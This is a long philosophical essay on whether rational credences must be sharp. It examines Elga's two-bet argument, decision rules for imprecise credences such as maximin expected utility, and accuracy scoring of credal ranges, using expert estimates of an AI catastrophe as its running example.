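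Elga objects that the narrowing rule would change people's opinions without any change in their evidence. Suppose your credence in rain is so imprecise that you could reasonably wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that isn't waterproof. If you choose the poncho, you become confident that it will rain, and if you choose the jacket, you become confident that it won't. All you have learned is what you are wearing, and you know that your clothes don't affect the weather and that no hidden talent for sensing rain guided your choice.

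The reader of the three estimates would have the same problem with her loans. If she refuses Bet A, only the members at 20% or more remain, and her credence becomes 20% to 40%. If her friend had offered Bet B first and she had refused it, her credence would have become 1% to 10%. She would end up much more worried about AI in the first case, only because of the order of the offers.

### Sally's plan

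A person might make a plan instead of changing her beliefs. On this proposal, whenever she acts, she also commits herself to later actions that fit what she has just done, and she keeps that commitment unless something unforeseen happens. If she refuses Bet A, she plans to accept Bet B and then accepts it, although her credence in H is as imprecise as before. If she is offered only Bet B, she has no plan to keep and may refuse.

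Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. Someone offers her Bet B in two different situations. In one, she has just refused Bet A, and in the other, nobody has ever mentioned Bet A. In both, she will win $15 if she accepts and it rains, lose $10 if she accepts and it doesn't, and neither win nor lose anything if she refuses. Her beliefs about rain are also the same, and she knows what each choice would bring. Her choices in the two situations are therefore alike in every respect she cares about, and Elga infers that rationality can't demand different things of her. But according to the planning proposal, she must accept Bet B if she has refused Bet A, and may refuse it if she hasn't.

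Sally could have had a certain $5 by accepting both bets, but she lost that chance when she refused Bet A. When she is offered Bet B, she can only choose between nothing and a gamble that divides her committee. If she takes the gamble and it stays dry, she will be $10 worse off than if she had refused both bets. Accepting Bet B no longer guarantees her anything, so it is hard to say what she would gain by keeping to the plan.

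A defender of planning might reply that the two situations differ, because only the Sally who has refused Bet A would be breaking a plan. Elga asks whether she minds breaking it. If she would feel guilty, or if changing her mind is tiring or burdensome, she isn't the person he described, who cares only about money. If she doesn't mind, he can't see why breaking it should count against her choice. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a bare rule against breaking mirrors, since breaking a mirror matters only when someone has a reason not to do it.

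Some philosophers, called resolute choice theorists, think that people have a reason to keep plans of this kind, because in some circumstances people who stick to their plans satisfy their desires better than people who reconsider. Elga acknowledges this view and doesn't try to settle the dispute, but he is persuaded by an objection that Michael Bratman adapted from J. J. C. Smart's complaint against rule utilitarianism. Smart called it "rule-worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

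### Judging the whole sequence

The last proposal, which Elga adapts from work by Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, applies standards of rationality to sequences of actions as well as single actions. Refusing either bet is permissible as a single action, but refusing both in sequence is not. This may seem to avoid the difficulty about Sally, because her refusal of Bet B is permissible by itself in both situations.

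Elga replies that a perfectly rational person has to avoid irrational sequences as well as irrational actions. If Sally has already refused Bet A, refusing Bet B would complete an irrational sequence, so she can't refuse it and remain perfectly rational. If nobody has offered her Bet A, she can refuse Bet B without fault, because doing so completes no such sequence. So under this proposal, as under the planning proposal, she still faces different requirements in the two cases even when everything she cares about is the same.

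The published paper reverses these two verdicts because Elga swapped "first" and "second" when describing the situations. He corrected this in his errata. The errata do not mention that he made the same slip once in his discussion of plans, but the rest of that passage makes the correct reading clear.

Elga's objections to planning and to judging sequences rely on the principle that what a person should do now depends only on her present beliefs and on how her present options would turn out in the respects she cares about. A person with a sharp credence can satisfy this principle without refusing both bets, because her credence settles what to do about each bet, whatever she did about the other. A person with an imprecise credence can't always do so if she is free to refuse either bet. Anyone who thinks that a past choice can bind a rational person for its own sake will reject the principle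 and have no reason to worry about Sally's case.

### From choices back to beliefs

Elga thinks that if a perfectly rational person could have an imprecise credence, there would be a good account of how it should guide her choices. He finds fault with every rule for choosing that he considers, so he concludes that no such person exists and that SHARP is true. The argument could fail if he overlooked an acceptable rule or if refusing both bets is not irrational, and critics have made both objections.

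If Elga's argument is sound, it applies to every proposition, including the one about AI catastrophe, and Weber's advice to spread the difference is wrong for perfectly rational people. The reader could no longer give "1% to 40%" as her ideal answer. This would hold even if the evidential argument were right that nothing in the three estimates singles out a number, because Elga claims only that a person without a number has no acceptable way to make decisions, not that the evidence always singles one out.

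She would still not know which number her credence should be. At 8%, she would accept Bet A and refuse Bet B. At 17% she would accept both, and at 40% she would accept only Bet B. In each case she avoids the mistake Elga describes, as would someone who picked a credence by throwing dice and used it for both bets. Elga's equal weight view would give her some guidance about the number, but it rests on separate reasons, and neither it nor the view that a credence must be a single number implies the other.

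It also wouldn't follow that only one number is permissible, since a reader at 8% and her neighbour at 17% would both avoid that mistake. Suppose a third person offers to sell a promise for $90 and to buy one for $92, where each promise pays $100 if there is no catastrophe. The reader values the promise at $92, so she would buy one, and her neighbour values it at $83, so she would sell one. Together they would gain $2 whatever happened, but Elga's argument doesn't require them to agree on a credence first.

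## How well do the replies to Elga work?

Someone who wants to keep the range from 1% to 40% can deny that refusing both bets is a mistake. Otherwise she needs a decision rule that prevents the mistake but still lets her refuse either bet when it is offered alone. Philosophers have tried both replies, and at least one rule passes Elga's test, though it has a drawback.

### Is refusing both bets really a mistake?

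Levi thinks that a rational person may refuse both bets. Chandler doesn't go as far, but he complains that Elga gives no reason for thinking otherwise and only invites readers to share his reaction. The reader of the three estimates earns $10 by taking both bets and nothing by refusing both. But the familiar principle that a rational person never chooses an option that turns out worse in every case doesn't rule out refusing both, because, as Chandler points out, she never has to choose between both bets and neither. When her friend offers Bet A, either answer leaves open whether she will take Bet B. If she refuses Bet A, she then chooses between Bet B and nothing, and Bet B isn't better than nothing in every case.

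So Elga's argument needs a principle about series of choices, and Chandler is right that Elga hasn't argued for one. It is still hard to see how the reader could justify refusing both bets.

According to Mahtani, Sarah Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) describes cases of the same form in which refusing both bets doesn't seem foolish, because the person changes her mind between them. Typically a good deal of time passes, or changing her mind takes some psychological effort. Suppose a friend offers the reader Bet A in January, when the reader is inclined to believe the expert at 40%, and she refuses. After weeks of going over the same arguments, she comes to believe the expert at 1%, and in March she refuses Bet B. She has missed out on $10, but few people would call her foolish.

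Mahtani accepts Moss's point but replies that it doesn't apply to Elga's case, because the second bet comes straight after the first. She also wants the bets to be about something hardly worth agonising over, and rain fits that condition better than an AI catastrophe does. But a sharp credence can change in the same way, from 40% in January to 1% in March, and its holder will then refuse both bets too. Moss's cases excuse some people who miss a certain gain, but not someone who refuses both bets within a minute.

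Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that someone with an imprecise credence can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. One could naturally question his assumption that Sally must have the same duties whether or not she has already refused Bet A.

### Should earlier choices count?

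Resolute choice theorists such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that a rational person sometimes keeps to a plan that she would otherwise drop. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Elga's paper, Michael St Jules appealed to an example called Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in the desert. A driver will take you to town only if you will pay him $1,000 when you get there, and he is so good at reading faces that you can't deceive him. Paying gains you nothing once you are in town, but the driver would have left you behind if you were the kind of person who wouldn't pay.

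The hitchhiker's commitment gets her a lift, but Sally's plan has no such benefit once she has refused Bet A. The $5 she gave up is not a good reason to keep to the plan, just as the price of a cinema ticket is not a good reason to sit through a bad film.

A defender of plans might answer that intentions matter in themselves. Michael Bratman's earlier objection to such plans had persuaded Elga, but in a 2012 paper that Mahtani cites, Bratman argues that intentions have "a kind of default status". On this view, a rational person keeps an intention until she changes her mind about her reasons for forming it. This would explain why Sally should take Bet B if she had planned to, but not why she should take it if she refused Bet A on a whim, with no plan for Bet B.

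The other way to make past choices count is to judge a series of choices as a whole. As Mahtani reports, Brian Weatherson says that a permissive rule "must be expressed in terms of the reasonableness of sets of decisions". If the reader's answers to the two offers count as a single action, every member of her committee votes against refusing both. Jonathan Weisberg has complained that Elga sometimes describes the answers as one action and sometimes as two.

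Weatherson's proposal needs some account of which choices belong together. Mahtani imagines a person whose credence in rain is 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers her two tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, one for 50 cents and the other for 51. She buys both on a whim. Five minutes later he returns, cancels the sales because the betting slips have blown away, and makes the same offers again. This time she refuses both. Mahtani thinks that a rational person could do this. The rule that a person's credence narrows when she acts would forbid it, because once she had bought the 51-cent ticket, only the members at 51% or more would remain on her committee.

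Someone who judges sequences of choices can say that Bets A and B form a sequence, while the two rounds of offers don't. Mahtani suggests that, for choices to form a sequence, the person might have to see them as parts of a larger action. A plainer difference is that the gambler loses nothing by changing her mind about the lost slips, while Sally gives up a certain gain if she refuses both of Elga's bets. But once she has refused Bet A, she can't recover that gain by accepting Bet B, so Elga's objection still stands against anyone who thinks that refusing A obliges her to accept B.

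### When there is no fact about what to do

Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, answers the objection about Sally without saying that past choices count. He thinks a person's credence can be vague the way the word "tall" is. On a common theory of vagueness, a statement containing a vague word is definitely true if it is true wherever one reasonably draws the line, definitely false if it is false wherever one reasonably draws it, and otherwise neither. Roberts applies this theory to the phrase "your credence", treating each member of the committee as one acceptable way of making the phrase precise.

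He can then keep the ordinary rule that a person should choose the option with the highest expected value given her credence. In the loan bets, refusing Bet A is wrong when her credence is below 20%, and refusing Bet B is wrong when it is above 10%, so at least one refusal is wrong whatever her credence is. If her credence is vague between 1% and 40%, neither refusal is definitely wrong. If she refuses both, she has definitely made a mistake, but there is no fact about which refusal it was.

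Whether or not Sally has refused Bet A, it is indefinite whether she must accept Bet B. On the credences that favour refusing Bet B, her mistake was refusing Bet A, and Roberts says that accepting Bet B would only add to that mistake. Susanna Rinard published a similar decision theory in 2015.

This is a clever answer to Elga, but it gives the reader little help. When her friend offers her Bet A, it is indefinite whether she may accept it and whether she may refuse it. She learns that she has definitely gone wrong only when it is too late to take both bets. Roberts accepts that it is sometimes indeterminate what rationality requires.

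Roberts's view also concedes something to Elga. On every way of making the reader's credence precise, it is a single number, so she definitely has a one-number credence, though no particular number is definitely hers. Elga meant to rule out vague credences too (his abstract lists them beside interval-valued ones), so he and Roberts do disagree. But someone who thinks that three conflicting estimates support no number at all may not want a theory on which she definitely has one. Roberts thinks she has no choice, and he sees no answer to Elga for people who believe that a credence can simply be an interval.

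### A cautious rule that looks ahead

Such an answer exists if the person with the interval is cautious and thinks ahead. Under maximin expected utility, she compares acts by their worst expected values. For the reader whose range is 1% to 40%, the worst expected value is −$20 for Bet A and −$9 for Bet B. Refusing is worth $0, so she would refuse either bet if it were the only one on offer.

She knows, however, that both offers are coming. Before she answers the first, she can work out what she will do about the second:

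| | Worst expected value |
|---|---|
| After accepting Bet A, accept Bet B | $10 |
| After accepting Bet A, refuse Bet B | −$20 |
| After refusing Bet A, accept Bet B | −$9 |
| After refusing Bet A, refuse Bet B | $0 |

If she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, because a certain $10 is better than −$20. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B. When she is offered Bet A, she is therefore choosing between $10 and nothing, so she takes both bets.

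This is why Elga no longer counts the rule as permissive. He changed his mind after a long correspondence with Teddy Seidenfeld and credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with finding the error independently. He concedes that maximin expected utility "escapes the criticisms" in his paper.

Sally causes no trouble for the rule either. It tells her to accept Bet B only if she has already accepted Bet A, so she should refuse Bet B whether she refused Bet A or was never offered it. Mahtani explains that already having Bet A makes a difference to something Sally cares about, since Bet B is risky on its own but guarantees a profit when combined with Bet A. The rule also makes future choices relevant to present ones, but Elga never objected to that. A person who cares only about money has good reason to consider what a choice now will lead to.

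Chandler proves that the result holds for Elga's bets whatever the range, provided that the person knows her own credal set and is certain that it won't change with respect to H, that she will choose rationally at the second step, and that she will remember what she did at the first. He calls these conditions fairly weak and says that Elga has given no reason to condemn people who refuse both bets but don't meet them.

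The permissive rules let the reader refuse both bets even if she looks ahead. They leave Bet B optional, so she can't work out in advance whether she will take it. Suppose she expects to toss a coin over Bet B whatever she does about Bet A. By the lights of the committee member at 40%, accepting Bet A is then worth $10 if she takes Bet B and −$20 if she doesn't, an average of −$5. Refusing Bet A is worth $30 if she takes Bet B and nothing if she doesn't, an average of $15. That member still opposes Bet A, so she may refuse it. The member at 1% then allows her to refuse Bet B. Chandler proves the same point with a committee of two, one certain that H is true and the other certain that it is false. His printed calculation is for the member who favours accepting Bet A, but his conclusion is correct, because the other member expects −$2.50 from accepting and $7.50 from refusing.

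### Can people predict their own bets?

Mahtani thinks defenders of maximin expected utility assume that people with imprecise credences know their own future choices, when they usually don't. She compares such people to someone who glimpses a large jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150. He is sure it holds at least one and fewer than a million, but he is unsure about 150. He might toss a coin or go by his feelings, and he could easily have given the other answer.

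She argues that betting behaviour is typically unstable in the same way when a credence is imprecise. The reader would gladly pay $50 for a bet that returns $100 if there is no catastrophe, would refuse to pay $99.50, and would waver at $80. If the reader's answers to such offers depend on a whim, she can't predict what she will do about Bet B, and the argument for accepting Bet A fails.

The reader doesn't need to be certain that she will accept Bet B after accepting Bet A, though. If the chance that she will is q, then at a credence of 40%, accepting Bet A is worth 10q − 20(1 − q) dollars, which is positive if q is more than two thirds. So she should accept Bet A if she is, say, 80% confident that she will also accept Bet B. If she would decide on Bet B by tossing a coin whether or not she accepted Bet A, the worst expected value is −$5 for accepting Bet A and −$4.50 for refusing it. She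 would then refuse Bet A, and she might end up refusing both.

Mahtani's deeper complaint is that a person who always follows maximin expected utility isn't the kind of person that defenders of imprecise credences set out to describe. She asks why anyone would say that a person lacks a sharp credence if her betting were perfectly stable. Levi and Joyce, who argue from the evidence and not from wavering, could reply that a perfectly rational person whose evidence supports only a range would have that range and never waver, since she would follow a definite rule for using it. Mahtani herself says instability is typical of imprecise credences but not essential to them, because someone might deliberately settle all her arbitrary choices in the same way.

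Mahtani also turns the point against Elga. If people with sharp credences can still bet unstably, their sharp credences don't explain why refusing both bets is irrational. If sharp credences guarantee stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational, since nearly everyone wavers over some bets. Elga can reply that hardly anyone is perfectly rational. But Mahtani thinks refusing both bets is stupid in the everyday sense, so an explanation that covers only ideal reasoners doesn't account for it.

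### The price of caution

In the same errata, Elga notes that maximin expected utility sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. He credits Seidenfeld (2004) with the discovery and Yoaav Isaacs with a very simple example.

An example of this kind is possible with the urn that Levi borrows from Ellsberg, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and hides it. You may have one of two tickets, which each pay $90 if they win:

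| | Wins if the ball is | Expected value | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | black or yellow | $60 | $60 |
| Ticket 2 | red or yellow | $30 to $90 | $30 |

Under maximin expected utility, you choose Ticket 1. Now suppose a friend will tell you whether the ball is yellow before you choose. If it is yellow, both tickets win and your choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, the ball is red or black. There may be no black balls in the urn, so Ticket 1 is now worth $0 at worst. Ticket 2 wins if the ball is red and is worth $30 at worst, so you will choose Ticket 2.

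Whatever your friend says, you will then end up with exactly what Ticket 2 pays. Before you hear him, the lowest value you put on that payoff is $30, while you value Ticket 1 at $60. So you should be willing to pay any amount below $30 to stop him from telling you.

Different committee members determine your choice at different times. Before your friend speaks, Ticket 2 looks bad because there may be no yellow balls, but afterwards Ticket 1 looks bad because all 60 may be yellow. You would like to decide now to take Ticket 1 whatever he says, but you know you won't stick to that plan. If you could bind yourself to it, you would have no reason to pay, so a defender of the rule might want resolute choice after all.

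Someone with a sharp credence never has to pay to avoid information in a case like this. She would change her choice only if her new credence favoured another option, and she now expects such changes to be worth making on average.

The rule can also make useful research look worthless. The reader with a credence of 17% would pay up to about 6.7 units to learn which expert had judged the evidence correctly before deciding whether to spend 20 units on preventing a loss of 100. Suppose another reader follows maximin expected utility and refuses to give the experts any probabilities, so every weighting of them is on her committee. Without the research, she would buy the precaution, because it costs 20 and her worst expected loss is 40. With the research, her worst case is the weighting on which the expert at 40% is certainly right. She would still buy the precaution for 20 in that case, so she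 would pay nothing for the research.

Mahtani thinks drawbacks like these don't settle the argument, because anyone who rejects a rule over them has to weigh them against how implausible it is that every rational credence is sharp. Elga says only that some people find the rule's verdicts surprising or counterintuitive.

Other rules that give definite answers may have worse problems. Elga's errata include a correction by Moss about the midpoint rule. He had said that someone who follows it bets just like someone with sharp credences, but Moss showed that she may not. Suppose the three AI experts also estimate the probability that AI progress will stall without a catastrophe:

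| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1% | 10% | 40% | 20.5% |
| Stall | 9% | 60% | 20% | 34.5% |
| One or the other | 10% | 70% | 60% | 40% |

No probability function matches the midpoints, because 20.5% and 34.5% add up to 55%, not 40%. If we ignore the difficulty of collecting the winnings, a reader who valued each ticket separately would pay $20.50 for a ticket worth $100 in a catastrophe and $34.50 for a ticket worth $100 in a stall. She would also sell, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 in either case, so she would lose $15 whatever happened.

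### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

The 2026 discussion of Elga's paper began in July, when Vasco Grilo posted a link to it. Grilo agrees with Elga, so he is not worried by a different argument that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other, because that argument assumes imprecise credences. Under the link he posted a summary written by the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Elga took a quick look at the summary and told Grilo he had found nothing wrong with it. Some later comments also contain text by Claude, but the most useful replies came from the human participants.

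Evan LaForge says that he would refuse a bet at 2:1 on either side of a match between two teams he knew nothing about, but would take both bets if he knew he would be offered both. He therefore treats Elga's case as one choice among four options: Bet A, Bet B, both or neither. Taking neither is worse than taking both, so he rules that out and chooses from the other three. He acknowledges that this is close to judging the sequence as a whole. He thinks a person who planned to take only Bet B would take it when offered, because a rational person doesn't change her mind without new information. But a person with a range of probabilities needn't have ranked Bet B above nothing, so she could refuse it without changing her mind.

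In St Jules's own solution, the reader looks ahead but doesn't need plans. If she accepts Bet A, she can't end up refusing both bets. If she refuses it and can't guarantee that she will accept Bet B, she might end up with neither. Accepting Bet A can leave her with both bets or Bet A alone, and refusing it can leave her with Bet B alone or neither. Of the four possible comparisons between an outcome of accepting and an outcome of refusing, the whole committee agrees on only one, that both bets are better than neither. St Jules ignores the comparisons that divide the committee, so the only reason left is in favour of accepting Bet A.

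This seems to be the kind of rule that Elga said he couldn't find, except that it considers later choices instead of earlier ones. It forbids refusing the first bet while the second is in doubt, so it forbids refusing both. It also leaves each bet optional when offered alone, and it treats Sally's two situations alike. Its weakness is that it ignores comparisons on which the members disagree. If the reader would toss a coin over Bet B, the member at 40% implies that accepting Bet A makes her $20 worse off on average. St Jules's rule ignores that loss because other members disagree, and relies on the smaller advantage that they all agree on.

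Another participant, who posts as "simon", doubted that two bets known in advance are really a sequence. He later posted an explanation, produced by exchanging drafts with Claude, of a theorem the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. According to the explanation, someone behaves like a person with sharp credences if her choices meet several conditions in every possible series of decisions. She must treat the series as equivalent to a single choice among complete plans, carry out the plan she chose, and choose at each stage as she would if the series had begun there.

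The last of these conditions is close to Elga's principle about Sally. If the theorem is as the explanation describes it, anyone who treats the two bets as a single choice has accepted part of an argument for SHARP and can avoid its conclusion only by rejecting another part. Maximin expected utility satisfies the condition about stages but violates the equivalence with a choice among plans. In the urn example, a person following it would choose Ticket 1 if she had to fix her whole plan in advance, but would drop it on learning that the ball isn't yellow.

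### Does the range still guide action?

The loan bets make maximin expected utility look gentler than it is, because the calculation counts only the money that changes hands. The reader presumably minds the catastrophe itself. With a sharp credence, this makes no difference to the bets, since the catastrophe would cost her the same whatever she had done about them. With a range, it matters a great deal. Suppose that she regards the catastrophe as equivalent to losing $1,000:

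| | At a credence of 1% | At a credence of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bet | −$10 | −$400 |
| Bet A only | $9 | −$420 |
| Bet B only | −$19 | −$370 |
| Both bets | $0 | −$390 |

The worst value in every row is now at 40%. She refuses Bet A and accepts Bet B, just as she would if her credence were exactly 40%. The same holds for these bets whenever she thinks the catastrophe is worse than losing $100. Her credence is still a range, but the estimates of 1% and 10% no longer affect what she does. If a fourth expert said 90%, she would act on 90%. Elga complained that the midpoint rule makes ranges pointless by requiring exact prices, and the same complaint applies here.

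St Jules's rule keeps more of the range. On this rule, the committee's split leaves the reader free unless looking ahead gives her a reason that all the members accept. The approaches come apart over a precaution that prevents a loss of 100 units in the catastrophe:

| Cost of the precaution | Sharp credence of 17% | Maximin expected utility | St Jules's rule | Vague credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
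| 0.5 units | buy | buy | buy | definitely buy |
| 5 units | buy | buy | optional | indefinite |
| 30 units | don't buy | buy | optional | indefinite |
| 50 units | don't buy | don't buy | don't buy | definitely don't buy |

In the same discussion, Jim Buhler argued that the difference between a range and an easily changed sharp credence matters most when people have to fund something other than research. He imagined one project whose expected value is enormous but could be positive or negative, and another that is clearly good but more modest. Someone with a range might choose the modest project, while someone with a sharp credence of 51% that the enormous one is good might choose that one. Buhler wasn't sure of this, since the person with the range might instead find the two projects impossible to compare. Grilo replied that when the value of every project is so uncertain, a sharp credence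 makes the choice nearly arbitrary and a range makes it indeterminate, but the funder still has to choose by some criterion.

A reader whose probability is a range has the same problem with precautions that cost between 1 and 40 units. She can let the most worried expert decide, or she can treat the choice as open and settle it on grounds other than her credence in the catastrophe.

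## Is a range less accurate than a single number?

A reader with no decision to make may still care whether her credence in the AI catastrophe is accurate. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. Philosophers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the credence and that 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. If the catastrophe happens, the expert at 40% scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If it doesn't, she scores 0.4² = 0.16.

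### What averaging gains

The three experts and a reader who averages their estimates would score as follows:

| Credence in the catastrophe | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.717 | 0.057 |
| 17% | 0.689 | 0.029 |

If the reader adopted the credence of an expert picked at random, her expected score would be 0.717 if the catastrophe happens and 0.057 if it doesn't. If she adopted the experts' average, 17%, she would do about 0.028 better in both cases. The gain equals the variance of the three estimates, which is their average squared distance from the mean: (0.16² + 0.07² + 0.23²) / 3. If the experts had said 10%, 17% and 24%, averaging would gain her only about 0.003. So the more the experts disagree, the more she gains by averaging instead of picking one at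 random.

She doesn't beat every expert, though. If the catastrophe happens, the expert at 40% does much better, and if it doesn't, the experts at 1% and 10% do better. The argument therefore doesn't work for someone with a good reason to trust a particular expert. It also doesn't single out 17%, because any credence from 15.4% to 23.8% beats a randomly chosen expert whether or not the catastrophe happens. The mean is special only because it beats a randomly chosen expert by the same amount in both cases.

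Even that depends on using the Brier score. Another common measure, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. On this score, 8.3%, the geometric mean of the experts' odds, is the credence that beats a random expert by the same amount whether or not the catastrophe happens. On the Brier score, a reader at 8.3% does worse than a random expert if the catastrophe happens (0.84 against 0.717). This fits Pettigrew's finding that each way of averaging goes with its own measure of distance.

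### Equal weight, but not every time

In *With All Due Respect*, the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein uses accuracy to ask how much weight a person should expect to give her peers over many disagreements, rather than in any particular one. He finds that she should, on average, give them equal weight. But if she takes both herself and her adviser to be reliable, she should usually give more weight to whichever of them has the stronger opinion.

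An invented example shows how this combination can arise. On each of many days, one forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain and another gives 60%, and it rains on 75% of those days. The forecaster at 90% is closer to the truth three days in four. But on dry days her squared error is 0.81 against her colleague's 0.36, and both average 0.21, so neither is more accurate overall.

It is hard to say which AI expert has the strongest opinion. If strength is distance from 50%, it is the expert at 1%, and the reader should probably end up below 17%, as she would with the geometric mean. But if everyone would have started at 2% without special evidence, the expert at 1% has hardly moved and the expert at 40% has the strongest opinion. Levinstein's result about equal weight also describes an average over many disagreements, and the reader faces only one. Any weights she chooses will still give her a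 single number.

### What score should a range get?

The argument for averaging compares 17% with other single numbers. It can't show that 17% is more accurate than the range from 1% to 40%, because the Brier score applies only to numbers. Each of the three functions in the reader's credal set has a Brier score, and there are several obvious ways to turn these into a score for the whole set:

| Score for the set | If the catastrophe happens | If it doesn't |
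|---|---|---|
| Best member's score | 0.360 | 0.0001 |
| Worst member's score | 0.980 | 0.160 |
| Average of the members' scores | 0.717 | 0.057 |
| Score of the midpoint, 20.5% | 0.632 | 0.042 |

If a range gets the score of its best member, it beats 17% whatever happens. But then a range of 0 to 1 always gets a perfect score, and everyone should be as vague as possible. If a range gets the score of its worst member, or the average of its members' scores, 17% beats it whatever happens. The argument for averaging then becomes an argument against having a range at all. Scoring the midpoint treats the reader exactly like someone with a credence of 20.5%.

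The Brier score works well for single numbers partly because it is strictly proper, which means that a person with a sharp credence always expects that credence to score better than any other. Someone at 17% expects to score 0.141 with her own credence, 0.146 with 10% and 0.194 with 40%. She therefore has no reason to report a number she doesn't believe, or to think that some other number would be more accurate than her own. A strictly proper score for ranges would give the same assurance to someone whose range is 1% to 40%.

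In 2012, the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper score for ranges can be a real number and also change continuously, with no sudden jumps when a range changes slightly. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences* (2016) strengthens the result by showing that such a score would have to jump almost everywhere, even if infinite scores were allowed.

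The reason is that a range has two ends and a score is one number. A range from 10% to 20% can gradually widen to 10% to 30%, then narrow to 15% to 30%, then to 15% to 20%, and finally return to 10% to 20%. The ranges along the way are all different, but the score they would get if the catastrophe happened must return to where it began. If that score changes without jumps, two different ranges must get the same score if the catastrophe happens. One of them must do at least as well as the other if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so accuracy gives someone who holds the other range no reason to consider it uniquely best. Single numbers avoid this problem because the only way back from 20% to 10% is through the same numbers again.

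### What to give up

These requirements conflict, so anyone who wants to score ranges has to drop one. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, James Joyce would drop the requirement that the score be a single number. If a credence is a range, its distance from the truth may be a range too. The reader's inaccuracy would then run from 0.36 to 0.98 if the catastrophe happens, and from 0.0001 to 0.16 if it doesn't.

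Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that the same reasoning would make sharp credences impossible to score. Suppose someone is confident that it rains often in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany. He is accurate about Seattle and inaccurate about Munich, and combining the two into one number requires a judgement about how much each matters. If the need for that judgement is a good reason to give up numerical scores, it also undermines accuracy arguments for other norms, such as the argument that credences should obey the laws of probability.

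Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would drop strict propriety instead. Joyce defends it by arguing that a person can't rationally hold a credence while expecting another to be more accurate. But that argument still lets her expect another credence to be equally accurate, which strict propriety rules out. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think that strict propriety mainly serves experimenters, who want people to lose something by misreporting their beliefs.

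They then ask which scores remain if a rational person may think other credences just as good as her own. They still assume that the score is a number, depends only on the credence and the truth, and changes continuously. They also assume that a rational person never holds a credence when another is certain to score better. They require one range to score better than another if all its numbers are nearer the truth than all of the other's. Adding numbers that are all further from the truth must not improve a range's score, and adding numbers that are all nearer must not worsen it. They prove that every range then gets exactly the same score as some single number between its ends, whatever the truth turns out to be.

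One example is to score a range by its midpoint. A credence of 50% and the range from 0 to 1 then always get the same score, so the score doesn't depend on how wide a range is. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think a range's width reflects the quality of someone's evidence, not her accuracy.

### Can accuracy require a range?

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, uses a closely related proof to argue against Joyce. Joyce holds that some evidence requires a range, and that the rules of evidence have "no independent normative status" and matter only because following them helps people to be accurate. Schoenfield thinks these two views are inconsistent.

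Her argument depends on a principle she calls PERMISSION. Suppose that, on every acceptable measure of accuracy, a belief state has some alternative that is at least as accurate whatever the truth is. Then rationality can't require that belief state. Someone told to adopt it could ask why they shouldn't adopt the alternative, and it would be hard to answer by appealing only to accuracy.

Schoenfield's example is a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95. On Joyce's view, this evidence requires the whole range. Schoenfield first supposes that accuracy can be measured by a number. She assumes that the measure agrees with some plausible, continuous measure for sharp credences, that both have the same best and worst scores, and that no credal set made up of probability functions is dominated. One state dominates another if it is more accurate in some case and never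 less accurate.

If the coin lands heads, the scores of sharp credences run continuously from the best to the worst, so for any range, some sharp credence has the same score as the range. If the two scored differently on tails, whichever did better would dominate the other, and Schoenfield has assumed that this never happens. So the sharp credence and the range score the same either way, and PERMISSION implies that nobody is ever required to have the range.

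If a measure of accuracy satisfies the assumptions of Schoenfield's proof, some single number is exactly as accurate as the reader's range of 1% to 40%, whether or not the catastrophe happens. But that number depends on the measure, so the proof doesn't establish which number she should adopt.

A second proof covers accuracy measures that don't use numbers. It assumes that accuracy depends only on a person's credences and on which propositions are true. For the coin, someone with the range from 0.05 to 0.95 has the same range for heads and for tails, so she is equally accurate however it lands, as is someone at 50%. If the range were more accurate than 50% when the coin landed heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin landed tails, and so would dominate 50%. Schoenfield rules that out, so 50% is never less accurate than the range.

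This proof covers only ranges centred on 50%, which excludes 1% to 40%. Schoenfield says that it may generalise but doesn't try to show it. This limitation does little to help a defender of the reader's range, at least on Joyce's proposal. At 17%, the reader's inaccuracy is 0.689 if the catastrophe happens, which is well inside the 0.36 to 0.98 that her range would score. If it doesn't happen, her inaccuracy is 0.029, which is also inside the range's scores for that case. Unless a score in the middle of a range counts as worse than the range, 17% is not less accurate than 1% to 40% in either case, and PERMISSION again implies that she isn't required to have the range. Both proofs cover only one proposition and its negation, but a credal set can also represent judgements about how several propositions are connected.

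### Can accuracy allow a range?

Schoenfield argues that treating ranges as optional is a problem too, because her second proof also works in reverse. A range centred on 50% is never less accurate than 50%. By PERMISSION, a credence of 50% is then never required, even for a coin you know is fair. That contradicts the Principal Principle, the widely accepted rule that people should match their credences to the objective chances when they know them.

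Schoenfield concludes that someone who cares only about accuracy and accepts the Principal Principle should deny that ranges are ever permitted in cases like the mystery coin. Her argument assumes that no range is dominated, but she points out that anyone who thinks every range is sometimes permitted has to accept this. Someone who rejects ranges altogether can drop the assumption, since their view would be supported if every range turned out to be dominated.

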